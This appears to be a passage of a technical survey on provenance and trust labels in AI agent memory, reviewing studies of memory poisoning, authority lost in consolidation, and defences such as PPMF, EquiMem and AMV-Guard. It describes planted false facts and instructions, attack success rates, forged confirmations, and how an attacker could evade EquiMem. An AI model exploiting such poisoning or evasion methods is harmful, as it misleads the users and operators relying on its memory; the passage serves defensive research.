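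*Utility Under Attack* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a store that ranks search results partly by source. The ranking protected the store only by excluding all untrusted content. That does no harm if the content is worthless, but if some of it is useful, an attacker could exploit the rule to keep it from the agent. A screening system that checked the content of new entries was good at catching hidden instructions but caught none of 360 planted false facts, presumably because a false fact can look exactly like a true one.

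### Authority lost in consolidation

Zhan and colleagues built AuthMem-Bench to test whether a memory's authority survives when a model rewrites it. They started from 50 conversations in which agents help customers of airlines, shops and telecom companies, and wrote seven pairs of histories for each. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, such as the customer's home city. The customer states it in one history, while in the other it comes only from a document, a tool or the assistant, and the customer never adopts it. A later request depends on the claim without repeating it, so the agent has to rely on memory. The agent should carry out the request only if the claim came from the customer. Everything else in the two histories is the same, so any difference in behavior has to come from the source.

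The researchers combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from products such as Mem0 and LangMem, with seven models. In 48 of the 49 configurations, at least some unauthorized claims came out looking as if the customer had authorized them. The remaining configuration avoided this only by discarding all 350 unauthorized claims.

The figure of 48 counts a configuration even if the failure was rare. On average, the models gave 17.8% of the unauthorized claims more authority than their source allowed, kept 8.2% with the right limits, and dropped the other 74.0%. So about two thirds of the unauthorized claims that reached memory had lost their limits. When the researchers made models keep the claim, telling them to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement cut the failure rate from 55.8% to 9.9%.

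In a separate experiment, Zhan and colleagues gave stored claims directly to seven models and measured which actions the models took. The authority labels had three levels: authorized, attested (someone credible said it, but the user didn't) and unendorsed.

| What the agent saw | Unauthorized actions taken | Authorized actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| The claim without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
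| The claim and a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with its source described in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim and its correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim, its source and its correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |
| The claim and the lowest label of any source in the conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |

Without the source, the agents acted on authorized and unauthorized claims about equally often. The general warning halved both kinds of action. Kwon's instruction to distrust memory similarly made agents more cautious but not more selective. Correct labels removed most of the unauthorized actions and none of the authorized ones. Most of the remaining failures came from GPT-5.4 mini, which still took 33.1% of the unauthorized actions, compared with an average of 1.2% for the other six models.

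Those labels came from the benchmark's answer key, but software can also produce them. In a full pipeline, a model picked the message that best supported each memory, and a fixed rule turned that message's speaker into a label. The labels agreed with the reference in 98.7% of 4,453 memories. Unauthorized actions fell from 59 to 0 in 350 cases, and authorized actions went from 139 to 140, which is only 40% of the total. The model never stored 94 of the 350 authorized claims, and labels can't fix that. In the other 116 failures, it stored the claim but the agent didn't complete the action correctly. The rule counts everything from a tool as unendorsed, so a "correct" label means only one that follows this policy. A limit that A copied from the provider's manual would also be unendorsed.

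### Merged entries and the least trusted source

The last row of the table above shows the effect of too much caution. Zhan and colleagues gave every memory the lowest label of any source in the whole conversation. The conversations contained tool outputs, so even what the customer had said directly got the label of an unrelated tool output. Four of the seven models then took no actions at all, and two took almost none. The average of 5.1% came almost entirely from GPT-5.4 mini, which took about 35% of both kinds of action and was evidently little affected by the label.

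A better rule considers only the sources that support a particular claim. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, write it as

authority(claim) ≤ min { authority(source) : source supports the claim }

Suppose B's summary contains both the user's instruction to use the paid account and the limit from the forum. A single label for the whole entry would make C doubt the user's instruction. Labeling each claim separately applies the forum's low trust level only to the limit.

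Ouyang and Hou tested two rules on 13 legitimate tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted material, such as paying a bill while an outside note is in view. Blocking every sensitive action while untrusted material was in context prevented all 13 tasks from being completed. Checking the source of each detail, such as the recipient and the amount, allowed nine to be completed, sometimes by replacing an untrusted value with one from a trusted bill. It also blocked the attacker's value in all 13.

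Even a minimum for each claim can be too strict. It suits a claim that needs all of its sources, for example if one page gives the limit and another lists the accounts it covers. But if the provider's manual and a forum post both state the whole claim, the manual is enough, and finding the forum post shouldn't make C trust the limit less. Otherwise anyone could weaken a well-supported memory by repeating it in an unreliable source. The record therefore has to show whether each source supports the claim alone or only together with others.

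### Labels shown and labels enforced

Showing a model that a memory is untrusted may be enough, or the software may also have to stop the model from acting on it. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani compared the two approaches on six models in November 2026. Each model acted as an office assistant for 60 simulated sessions and learned details about invented companies, such as payment accounts and contact addresses, some from the user and some from outside documents. The documents also contained planted false details and instructions, 150 per model over five runs.

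As described earlier, the software labeled anything a model wrote after reading an outside document in the same session as untrusted. In one condition the models saw the labels but could do as they liked. In another, the software also applied rules:

- It never merged trusted and untrusted entries.
- A value from the user outranked any other.
- An untrusted memory couldn't start an action, and any action that needed an untrusted value required the user's approval.
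- An approved value became the user's own statement.

The table shows how many planted items later caused a wrong action. It also shows how many requests the agent completed correctly without involving the user, measured in separate runs with no planted items.

| Model | Attacks: no defense | Attacks: labels shown | Attacks: labels enforced | Unaided: no defense | Unaided: labels shown | Unaided: labels enforced |
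|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Without a defense, most of the variation came from what the models chose to save. Llama saved every planted item, while Haiku saved 6%. Visible labels were almost enough to protect four models, but not Terra or Llama. With enforcement, attacks succeeded only on Llama, and only when the simulated user approved a bad request, which happened one time in ten. If the user approved half of the bad requests, 15% of the attacks on Llama succeeded.

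With enforcement, every model completed 86% of requests unaided and needed the user for the other 14%. This figure follows from the test's design. The test had 105 requests with a known answer and 15 legitimate facts from outside documents, and the agent had to involve the user the first time it needed each fact (15/105 = 14%). After that, the fact counted as the user's own. The number of times an agent must involve the user therefore depends on how many outside facts it uses, not on how many tasks it does. An agent that deals with a new supplier every day would need to ask far more often than one that pays the same few suppliers every month.

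Filtering out memories by source can hurt performance more. According to Motwani, it cut legitimate actions from 93% to 53% in the authorization study mentioned above, though on a different set of tasks.

The most careful models did worse when they saw labels that nobody enforced. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku asked the user about untrusted details, but the next consolidation merged the user's answer with the untrusted entries and labeled the result untrusted, so the models asked again. 80 of Gemini's 155 exchanges were about something the user had already supplied. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries apart solved this problem.

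Provenance labels also made it possible to repair memory after false items had been saved. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had contained a planted item. Without labels, between 67% and 93% of the saved false items stayed in memory because nothing connected them to those documents. With labels, none stayed, though Motwani didn't measure how many legitimate memories were removed with them.

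The tests behind these results used simple attacks that didn't adapt to the defense, and assumed a user who always knew the right answer when asked. A real user might read the false account number back from the same email. Approval authorizes the agent to use a value, but it makes the value more likely to be true only if the user checks it.

### Why other studies found that models ignore source labels

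Several studies are less encouraging about visible labels. Kwon found that attributing a claim to a user gave little protection, and Xu and colleagues found that readable notes about the source did not stop small open models from acting on untrusted memories. In *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), a small model answered 45 of 64 questions correctly, but only 32 after the researchers added five contradictory summaries labeled with their source. It still got 45 right when software kept the summaries out of its input. This is weak evidence about labels in general, because the model also changed many of its answers when the researchers swapped the order of the options.

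Labels on search results had modest effects too. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), source names such as Reuters and Reddit made little difference to how often agents relied on a result. Labeling a result's reliability "Low" made all six models rely on it less, but their reliance remained high. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) inverted all the confidence scores attached to retrieved passages and found no change in accuracy over 3,000 questions.

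Differences between models are part of the explanation. In Motwani's test, when only untrusted memories were available for an action, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku used them in none of 566 cases, while Llama used them in 347 of 349. Motwani suggests that some vendors train their models to give less weight to material that arrives through tools, but didn't test this.

The labels also meant different things. Kwon's attribution was "a user states", and under Motwani's rules a statement from the user is trusted, so an agent that acted on it was not necessarily ignoring the source. A name like "Reddit" leaves the model to decide how much to trust the source, whereas "untrusted" specifies this directly. Zhan and colleagues found the same contrast within one experiment, where describing the source in the text cut unauthorized actions by 10 points and an explicit authority label cut them by 44.

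Finally, models may follow labels more closely when something is at stake. Sonnet never used an untrusted memory to carry out an action, but it used one in 74 of 156 cases where the user wanted only a draft. Tests that only ask questions are more like drafting than acting. Having a trusted alternative also matters. In all 990 cases where one of Motwani's models had both a trusted and an untrusted memory and used one of them, it chose the trusted one.

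A developer can't be sure in advance which kind of model an agent runs on, and an update can change the model's behavior. Clear labels are worth showing because they help many models choose well, but software should enforce any limit that matters.

### MAP-Graph, MemLineage and PPMF

Three systems enforce such limits by tracing a memory's origins and checking them before the agent acts. Xu and colleagues built one of them, PPMF, around their rule for merged claims. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents another, also called MAP-Graph.

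| | MAP-Graph | MemLineage | PPMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it limits trust | Multiplies penalties for everything in the entry's ancestry | Uses the worst trust level among strongly linked parents | Uses the lowest level among the claim's sources |
| Check before an action | Riskier actions need a higher score | Untrusted ancestry blocks sensitive actions | Risky actions need a recorded confirmation from the user |
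| Main weakness | Someone has to choose the penalties and thresholds | Missing or weak links hide the source | Forged or wrong records defeat it |

MAP-Graph is the only one of the three that gives each memory a graded score. It first removes entries that the agent has no permission to read, so a close match to the query can't override a restriction. It then multiplies the remaining entries' relevance by their path trust. Suppose an entry's least trusted source has a trust of 0.9, rewriting has reduced trust by 10%, and the writer has the default reliability of 0.95. Path trust is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.77, before a small bonus for highly trusted sources. That is enough for an ordinary action, which requires 0.60, but not for a high-risk one, which requires 0.85. An untrusted source anywhere in the ancestry cuts the score by a further 75%. These numbers are design choices, not measured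 probabilities, so C shouldn't read 0.77 as a 77% chance that the limit is right.

On 2,700 synthetic tasks with a small model, MAP-Graph allowed 1.5% unsafe actions, compared with 20.8% for a version that checked each entry's own record without tracing its ancestors. Removing the permission filter let every observed attempt at an unauthorized read succeed but slightly improved the overall scores, so a developer who looked only at task results would have missed the problem.

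MemLineage weights each parent by how much it influenced an entry. It ignores parents whose weight is at or below a threshold and gives the entry the lowest trust level among the rest. This keeps material that hardly affected an entry from lowering its trust level, but a long chain of rewrites can hide an untrusted source. Suppose the estimated weight is 0.9 at the first rewrite and falls by 30% at each later one. At the fifth rewrite, the weight is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the link to the outside source is lost, and by default MemLineage then treats the entry as trusted. The same happens if an agent writes an entry without recording its parent. Ouyang and Hou offer a stricter setting that blocks sensitive actions when a memory has no recorded parent, but it also blocks legitimate reminders that the user wrote directly.

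PPMF has the simplest check. An agent can use any outside memory for reading, but it needs a memory the user has confirmed for purchases, password changes and other actions with outside effects. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the check blocked every unauthorized high-risk action and allowed nearly all confirmed ones. Only the legitimate actions came with a record of confirmation, so any working check would have separated them from the rest, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds.

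The researchers' tests with damaged records are more informative. PPMF treats a missing source as unknown and a missing confirmation as no confirmation. When 20% of the provenance was missing, it still blocked every unauthorized action but completed only 81% of the legitimate ones. When the researchers forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of the attacks succeeded. A reading agent can therefore handle gaps in the record by being cautious, though it will complete less legitimate work, but this caution doesn't protect it from false records.

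## Recomputing reliability and deciding when to check

Agent C can also set A's 0.9 aside and judge the rate limit from other evidence, even if nobody has audited A's labels. How much work is worth doing to gather that evidence depends on how C plans to use the entry.

### Evidence other than the label

C could use five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What C can learn | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
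| Age | How long the limit has had to change | Whether 600 was ever right |
| Source | How often claims from that channel are right | Whether this claim is an exception |
| Agreement with other entries | Whether the claim fits the rest of the store | Whether the other entries are right, or copies |
| Original record | Whether the entry reports its source correctly | Whether the source was right and still is |
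| Fresh lookup | What the limit is now | Whether C looked in a reliable place |

The first three usually come with the entry or take one search to find, so software can use them on every entry. The other two take a separate step. C could recover the "probably" and the "paid accounts" that rewriting removed by opening the original record, but would need a fresh lookup to learn that the provider cut the limit last week. Kwon's access agents decided every request correctly once they could consult an authoritative directory.

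To account for an entry's age, C needs to estimate how often such facts change. If one in ten rate limits changes in a year, about 95% stay the same for six months. An entry that had a 73% chance of being right when A wrote it would then have about a 69% chance (0.73 × 0.95) six months later. C would lower the chance faster for prices, and not at all for a person's birthplace, since it doesn't change.

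### Whether models notice outdated entries

In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested how models handle entries that used to be true. They gave four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, 300 short scenarios, such as booking a meeting when the stored room is no longer the right one. The model picked one of three options. In half the scenarios it had only its memory, and in the other half the prompt also contained the current value from an authoritative tool. The table shows how often each model chose the outdated value.

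| What the model saw | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the outdated note | 92% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| The outdated and the current value, both as notes | 50% | 50% | 1% | 0% |
| The outdated note and the tool's current value | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with the note made to look newer and more plausible | 63% | 72% | 93% | 100% |

The first row is weaker evidence of misplaced trust than it looks, because the models had to choose something and had no other information. The last two rows are more informative. Larger models ignored a plain outdated note when they could see the current value, but were the easiest to mislead when the note looked recent.

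To find out why, Hu and Ramachandran varied four features of the note independently. Giving the note a newer date than the tool's value raised the share of outdated choices by 26 and 15 percentage points on the two smaller models, and by 52 and 56 points on the two larger ones. A one-day difference was enough, and longer gaps added little. An official-sounding source added only 11 to 14 points at every model size. The larger models read the dates correctly, which is probably why false dates misled them more.

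Preferring the newer of two values is usually sensible, but it can fail when an entry's date is misleading, which consolidation can easily cause. If B copies A's six-month-old limit into a summary today, the summary carries today's date, and C may prefer it to a manual page from last month. An entry should therefore record both when someone last observed the fact and when the entry was last rewritten.

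When the outdated and current values appeared together unmarked, the models were right 37% to 49% of the time. Adding an accurate source and date to each value raised that to 79% and 72% on the smaller models and to 90% and 95% on the larger ones. Removing the outdated value raised it to between 95% and 100%. The researchers knew which value was outdated from their answer key, but in practice software would have to identify it first.

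The largest of these models is small by current standards, so the trend across sizes may not continue in larger models. The problem also appears on STALE, a separate benchmark that Hu and Ramachandran cite. The best model reached 55.2% accuracy on its 400 scenarios with invalidated memories.

### How EquiMem scores an entry without self-reports

*EquiMem* (Meng, Narvekar and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest case for ignoring the confidence agents report. Its system protects a memory store that several agents share while they debate a problem. In each round, one agent proposes an entry and the others audit it. If the auditors voted, a confident proposer could get a false entry past hesitant auditors, and confident auditors could block a correct but tentative entry. Each auditor would also have little reason to check carefully, because its single vote would rarely decide the outcome.

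EquiMem never reads the agents' scores or votes. It uses the searches that the auditors were about to make anyway, and measures how the new entry would change the results. In the most common kind of store, software represents each text as a vector, as Σ-Mem does with questions, and a search returns the entries whose vectors are closest to the query's. EquiMem then works as follows:

1. It counts the stored entries close to the new one, r, and divides by the average count, r̄. The detection score is 1 − r/r̄. An entry in a crowded region would turn up in many searches and could influence a lot of later work, so it scores low.
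2. It picks one pending query at random from each auditor and runs it with and without the new entry. The distance between the two ranked lists is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. The alignment score is 1 minus the weighted average distance.
3. It multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, so a good score on one test can't fully make up for a bad score on the other.
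4. It admits the entry if the result is at least the median score of recently admitted entries.
5. It stores the score with the entry and uses it to shrink the entry's vector, so that entries with low scores are less likely to appear in later searches.

The weights in the second step depend on the auditors' past queries. An auditor gets less weight if its query is empty, malformed or unrelated to the material it said it was working on. For stores that keep facts as a graph, EquiMem runs similar checks on links, such as whether existing paths between two items support a new link between them.

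In one of the paper's examples, the agents must say where Alice works. The store contains the facts that she moved to Boston in March and started a job at a tech company in April. An agent proposes an entry placing her in San Francisco, because many tech companies are there, and states very high confidence. The entry gets a detection score of 0.61. But it pushes the Boston entry out of first place in one auditor's search and changes other searches too, so its alignment score is only 0.26. The combined score is √(0.61 × 0.26) = 0.40, below the threshold of 0.51, so EquiMem rejects the entry. A language model that judged the same entry on its own gave it 0.81.

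### EquiMem's results and its adversaries

Meng and colleagues tested EquiMem with six copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, using three debate systems, four memory designs and four benchmarks. EquiMem had the best score in all 48 combinations. The table gives the results for one memory design, MemoryBank, in one debate system, including versions of EquiMem with one part removed. HotpotQA has questions that draw on several documents, LoCoMo has questions about long conversations, ALFWorld has household tasks in a text-based world, and WebShop simulates online shopping.

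| | HotpotQA | LoCoMo | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 27.5 | 20.2 | 62.1 | 21.4 |
| Memory without a safeguard | 33.6 | 21.4 | 64.9 | 25.6 |
| Best of three other safeguards | 43.7 | 34.1 | 74.0 | 39.1 |
| EquiMem | 52.0 | 39.6 | 79.2 | 46.8 |
| EquiMem without detection | 45.0 | 32.9 | 70.7 | 36.8 |
| EquiMem without alignment | 39.4 | 25.7 | 74.0 | 38.0 |
| EquiMem without auditor weights | 47.0 | 33.6 | 75.3 | 42.3 |

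Alignment contributed most on the two question-answering benchmarks, and detection contributed most on the two that require actions. The auditor weights added 4 to 6 points, but this gain is less certain because scores typically varied by 3 to 9 points between runs. EquiMem makes no extra calls to a language model and added less than 4% to the running time, while safeguards that make such calls added 52% to 94%.

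When the researchers switched to a small DeepSeek model with a graph store, a simple filter that rejects unusual-sounding text scored slightly higher than their method on two of the four benchmarks.

Meng and colleagues then turned some of the six agents into adversaries, which planted false entries or submitted queries chosen to make a false entry look harmless. EquiMem's scores stayed within 2% to 5% of their normal level with one adversary and within 9% to 16% with three. Two other safeguards lost 19% to 35% with three adversaries and often did worse than having no memory.

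These attacks may have been easier for EquiMem to detect than a determined attacker's would be. The planted entries sat near the center of all the stored vectors, and the detection score is designed to detect that kind of crowding. In graph stores, the attack chose links that pass one of EquiMem's two detection checks but fail the other. An attacker who knew the method could instead write a false entry that affects only one rare search. Auditor weights offer limited protection because they depend on whether a query is well formed and on topic, and a dishonest agent can meet both conditions.

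### Consistency when the store is wrong

EquiMem's score depends only on the store, the new entry and the auditors' queries. If the true rate limit were 60 instead of 600 but these inputs stayed the same, the score would not change. So consistency with a store is evidence of truth only to the extent that the store is already right.

Suppose that the store holds one value for the limit and a new entry gives another, that one of the two is right, and that their errors are independent. If the stored value has a chance s of being right and the new one has a chance r, then given that they conflict, the new one is right with probability

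r(1 − s) / [r(1 − s) + (1 − r)s]

For a new entry with r = 73%, this gives 23% if stored values are right 90% of the time. If they are right half the time, the conflict makes no difference and C should stay at 73%. If they are right only 30% of the time, contradicting the store raises the new entry's chance of being right to 86%. A rule that rejects disruptive entries would then keep out corrections to a store that is mostly wrong.

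True updates pose the same problem in a good store. If Alice really took a job in San Francisco, an entry recording it would displace the Boston entry just as the false one did. Meng and colleagues expect useful entries to disturb searches differently from manipulative ones, but the alignment formula lowers the score for any change in the results. The detection formula is also odd, because it gives a perfect score to an entry unlike anything in the store and zero to one with an average number of neighbors. The software probably rescales this score, since one of the paper's examples reports 0.31 where the formula would give a negative number.

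Meng and colleagues describe two related ways EquiMem can fail. In a nearly empty store, any entry gets a full score of 1.0, because there is nothing for it to disturb. The second failure occurs when the agents share a mistake. In one case, four of five auditors associated Alice's new job with New York and searched accordingly, so a false entry placing her there scored 0.70 and was admitted to the store. Meng and colleagues suggest running the agents on different models to make shared mistakes less common.

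### Scores that combine several inputs

Other systems calculate an entry's reliability from several kinds of evidence. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MMA*, give each retrieved entry the score

w₁ × source + w₂ × age + w₃ × consensus

where the weights add up to 1. The source value is a fixed rating of the origin, the age value halves after a set period, and consensus is the average score of related entries, adjusted for how similar they are. The agent gives more weight to entries with high scores and can decline to answer when support is weak. Lu and colleagues removed each input in turn and compared the results with MIRIX, the memory system on which they built MMA:

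| Version | FEVER: accuracy | LoCoMo: wrong answers | MMA-Bench: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three inputs | 59.9% | 335 | 50.0% |
| Without source | 60.5% | 344 | 0% |
| Without age | 59.0% | 335 | 0% |
| Without consensus | 58.9% | 298 | 36.7% |
| MIRIX, without the score | 59.9% | 317 | 0% |

On FEVER, a test of factual claims, no input made a clear difference. All of its evidence comes from Wikipedia, so a source rating can't separate one piece of evidence from another. On LoCoMo's 1,542 questions, consensus made results worse, and the full score produced more wrong answers than no score. Lu and colleagues suggest that neighboring entries often share a topic without being relevant to the question. Similarity is also a poor test of agreement, since "the limit is 600" and "the limit is 60" are very similar sentences that contradict each other.

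The last column covers the questions in Lu and colleagues' own benchmark where an image supports a speaker with a good record. The zeros come from systems that answered "Unknown" every time. Source and age thus gave MMA enough confidence to answer, but it also answered when it shouldn't have. On questions with images but no valid evidence, MMA scored −0.38, while MIRIX scored a perfect 1.00 by answering "Unknown".

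Disagreement among stored entries can show that something is wrong without showing which entry is right. In *An Interpretable Memory Decision Controller for LLM Agents Based on Three-Signal Complementarity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a store that contained both correct answers and common misconceptions. The models gave false answers 53.0% of the time, compared with 23.0% without any memory. A controller that weighs relevance, agreement among the entries and the riskiness of the topic cut this to 23.3%, about the same rate as without memory, by lowering its trust when retrieved entries contradicted one another.

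*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model's confidence as one input among several. Its system, AMV-Guard, runs after an agent plans an action and before the agent executes it. The system predicts the chance that a memory entry is wrong from the entry's age, its source, the number of entries that support or contradict it, the stated confidence and several other features. Wang and colleagues fitted this prediction to cases with known outcomes and then recalibrated it.

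When the system used the stated confidence directly as the probability, it let 99% of actions through, and 65.8% of cases ended in a harmful action. With the fitted estimate, no cases ended in a harmful action, and every safe action still went ahead.

Much of this improvement may come from knowing the average error rate. The stated confidence had a calibration error and a Brier score of 0.319 each. The simplest explanation is that nearly every label was 1.0 and 31.9% of the claims were wrong. In that case, labeling every claim with the average accuracy would give a Brier score of 0.319 × 0.681 = 0.217. The fitted estimate did only slightly better, at 0.209. Wang and colleagues' comparisons don't isolate what stated confidence added to the other inputs.

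### When a check is worth its cost

Even a good estimate of reliability isn't enough for C to decide whether to look up the limit. Wang and colleagues give the example of a delivery address that an agent stored sixty days ago with a confidence of 0.72. The agent might reasonably send printed documents there without checking the address, but not something valuable.

Let p be the chance that the entry is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong entry, and c the cost of a check, in the same units as L. If C acts at once, its expected loss is pL. If it first makes a lookup that always gives the right limit, it pays c and avoids the loss. C should therefore check when

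p × L > c

Suppose a failed job is a loss of 5 and a lookup is a loss of 1. If C takes A's 0.9 at face value, the expected loss from acting without a lookup is 0.10 × 5 = 0.5, which is less than 1, so C should act. But 45 of A's 165 high-labeled entries were wrong. At that error rate, the expected loss is 0.273 × 5 = 1.36, so C should check.

Correcting the label changes C's decision only when the loss is between 3.7 and 10. In that range, C would skip a check it should make if it relied on the 0.9 label. Below 3.7 it should act without checking, and above 10 it should check, whichever figure it uses.

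The expected loss should include the losses of every agent that will rely on the result. Suppose ten agents each face an expected loss of 0.5 from the same entry, and a lookup counts as a loss of 1. An agent that considers only its own loss has no reason to check. Their combined expected loss is 5, so it makes sense for one agent to check and store the answer for the others.

### Checks that can be wrong

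The manual may itself be out of date. If a check catches only a fraction d of wrong entries and never rejects a right one, C should check when

p × d × L > c

With C's numbers, this becomes 1.36 × d > 1, so the lookup has to catch about three quarters of errors to be worthwhile.

A check may also reject a correct entry, or reveal that an entry is wrong without supplying the right value. C may then have to drop the job, which has a cost of its own. Suppose a check costs 1 and gives the right verdict 90% of the time, and dropping the job costs 3. If C starts with a 27.3% chance of error, a confirmation lowers it to 4% and a rejection raises it to 77%. If C acts after a confirmation and drops the job after a rejection, its options have these expected costs:

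- Act at once: 0.273 × L
- Check first: 1 + 0.318 × 3 + 0.027 × L = 1.95 + 0.027 × L
- Drop the job at once: 3

The 0.318 is the chance that the check rejects the entry, and the 0.027 is the chance that it confirms a wrong one. The best choice depends on the loss:

| Best choice | Using the corrected 73% | Using the stated 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | Loss below 8 | Loss below 17 |
| Check first | Loss from 8 to 38 | Loss from 17 to 146 |
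| Drop the job at once | Loss above 38 | Loss above 146 |

At a loss of 5, C should now act without checking, even using the corrected figure, because this check is a greater burden overall than the perfect lookup was. At a loss of 50, the check isn't worth running because too much risk would remain after a confirmation. Wang and colleagues prove that there is always an upper limit on the loss for which an imperfect check is worthwhile, and that the middle range, where checking is worthwhile, disappears if the check is too burdensome. Higher stakes therefore justify more checking only up to a point, beyond which C needs a better check or a person's decision.

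By the same reasoning, a check is useless if C would do the same thing whatever the result. But two checks can be useful together even if neither could change the decision alone. When Wang and colleagues let AMV-Guard consider pairs of checks on their development tasks, the share of safe actions it carried out rose from 17% to 100%.

### AMV-Guard in simulated tasks

Wang and colleagues tested whether taking the loss into account improves decisions. They kept the actions and memories the same and changed only the size of the loss, with 500 cases at each of three levels.

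| Policy | Checked, low loss | Checked, medium loss | Checked, high loss | Harmful actions, high loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 15.8% | 62.8% | 0% |
| AMV-Guard, ignoring the loss | 15.8% | 15.8% | 15.8% | 64.2% |
| Uncertainty alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28.2% |
| Age alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.4% |

AMV-Guard was the only policy that checked more as the loss grew. But at the medium loss level, it took harmful actions in 64.2% of cases, the same rate as the version that ignored the loss. Under its rule, those losses were small enough to risk acting without a check. If a developer sets the loss too low, the system will therefore follow the rule correctly and still do harm.

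In the main test, agents used simulated phone tools such as messaging and Wi-Fi settings, and most of the proposed actions rested on a wrong memory. Acting without checks did harm in 66.7% of cases. Checking everything still did harm in 23.7% of cases, because that policy didn't account for the risk that remained after the checks, and its average cost was 1.98 per task. AMV-Guard did no harm in the cases it could evaluate, at an average cost of 1.22. A version that chose all its checks in advance was equally safe, but its average cost was 1.84.

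Wang and colleagues transferred only AMV-Guard's decision rule to AppWorld, a different simulated environment, where it did less well. There, 7.9% of cases ended in harm, and the agent carried out only 71% of the safe actions.

The full system also has to work out which memories an action depends on. With unfamiliar tools, subjects or wording, it found 92% to 96% of the critical memories, and 8% to 15% of cases ended in harm. C could also miss a critical memory if it confirmed that paid accounts get 600 requests a minute but overlooked the stored claim that its own account is paid.

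## Writing useful labels and auditing them

Agent C can only weigh evidence that someone has kept. If an entry reads "Rate limit: 600 a minute, confidence 0.9", C has to repeat A's research to learn where the figure came from. A few more facts in the entry would save C much of that work. Developers can then check a sample of entries to see whether the labels are reliable.

### A sample entry

A found the limit in a forum post and was 0.9 sure of having read the post correctly. A better entry would look like this:

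| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Paid accounts may have a limit of 600 requests a minute; nobody has tested this. |
| Evidence | One forum post. A did not open the provider's manual. |
| Origin | Links to the post and to A's working record |
| Observed | 2 November 2026 |
| Last rewritten | 2 November 2026; no handoffs yet |
| Confidence | 0.7 that paid accounts had this limit on the date observed |
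| Set by | Agent A, with its model version, when asked for a probability |
| Status | Active |
| How to confirm | The rate-limit page of the manual |

The doubt belongs in the claim itself because agents heed it more reliably there than in a separate tag. The number comes with the statement it refers to, so A has to make a separate estimate for the limit. C can tell from the "set by" field whose track record applies. The two dates keep a copy made today from looking like a new observation.

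Software can fill in the dates, the links and the writer, so the model only has to supply the claim, the evidence, the confidence and a way to confirm the claim. When B copies the entry into a summary, the software should carry the fields over and add one to the number of handoffs.

The status field shows C whether the entry has been replaced, withdrawn or has expired. In *Knowing the Store*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) tested whether models could predict that a store held something they must no longer use, such as a cancelled trip. The models saw only the number of entries with each status and a list of topics, not the stored values. With an accurate summary, GPT-4.1 mini had an AUROC of 0.73 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. The scores fell to 0.60 and 0.71 with the status records that one memory store actually kept.

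Naming the withdrawn items instead of only counting them also helped. In a related test, this raised Haiku's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88 and Claude Opus 5's from 0.84 to 0.91. The stores were synthetic, and Mullick and Tüzün measured the models' judgment, not whether it led to better answers.

### Labels that survive compression

Careful labels are useless if the next consolidation removes them. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote each of 60 claims in two forms with the same content. One form put the source and the doubt in a bracketed aside, and the other used labeled fields for source, certainty and date. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compressed batches of eight notes to 25 or 12 words in total. A model that saw only the compressed text judged whether the claim still appeared as uncertain.

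The doubt survived more often in labeled fields than in asides, in 30.3% of cases compared with 14.4% on Haiku, and in 56.1% compared with 40.8% on Sonnet. On Haiku, fields did better for 37 claims and asides for two. With 25 words available, Haiku turned 28% of the claims with asides into plain facts, compared with 11% of those with fields. It dropped about half of the claims in either form.

Kwon found that padding the aside until it was the longest note in the batch did not make it survive more often. The labels themselves added 9.7 points on one model and 12.8 on the other. Writing the doubt as a full sentence added 12.5 points on one model and almost nothing on the other, so developers should test the exact wording with the model they use.

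These budgets are much tighter than most stores need. With looser budgets, the strongest model in an early test kept the doubt every time in both forms. An earlier run with only ten claims found no clear difference. Fields helped least when a claim's sources disagreed, and they barely helped Sonnet. In that case, two separate entries, each with its own source, may be safer.

Adding the doubt back afterwards is less promising. In a small pilot, Kwon had a model restore whatever its notes had left out. The model changed eight of ten notes, but none of the final memories improved, because it put the doubt in brackets and the next compression removed it. Telling the rewriting model to preserve hedges can help, but the surest protection is to keep the fields where that model can't edit them.

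### Scores, descriptions and facts

In the handoff experiment in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, a written description preserved more of the writer's uncertainty than a number did. A description can also help an agent decide what to do next, because it can give the reason for the uncertainty, which a score of 0.7 does not. The agent can ask for clarification if the question was ambiguous, search again if the first search found little, or compare the sources if they conflict.

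In one of the paper's examples, the question is which of two universities is older. The writing agent passes on that Tim Berners-Lee studied at Oxford. He attended The Queen's College, which is part of Oxford, and the agent chose the whole university over the college without saying so. The next agent needs to know about that choice and couldn't learn of it from a numerical confidence label.

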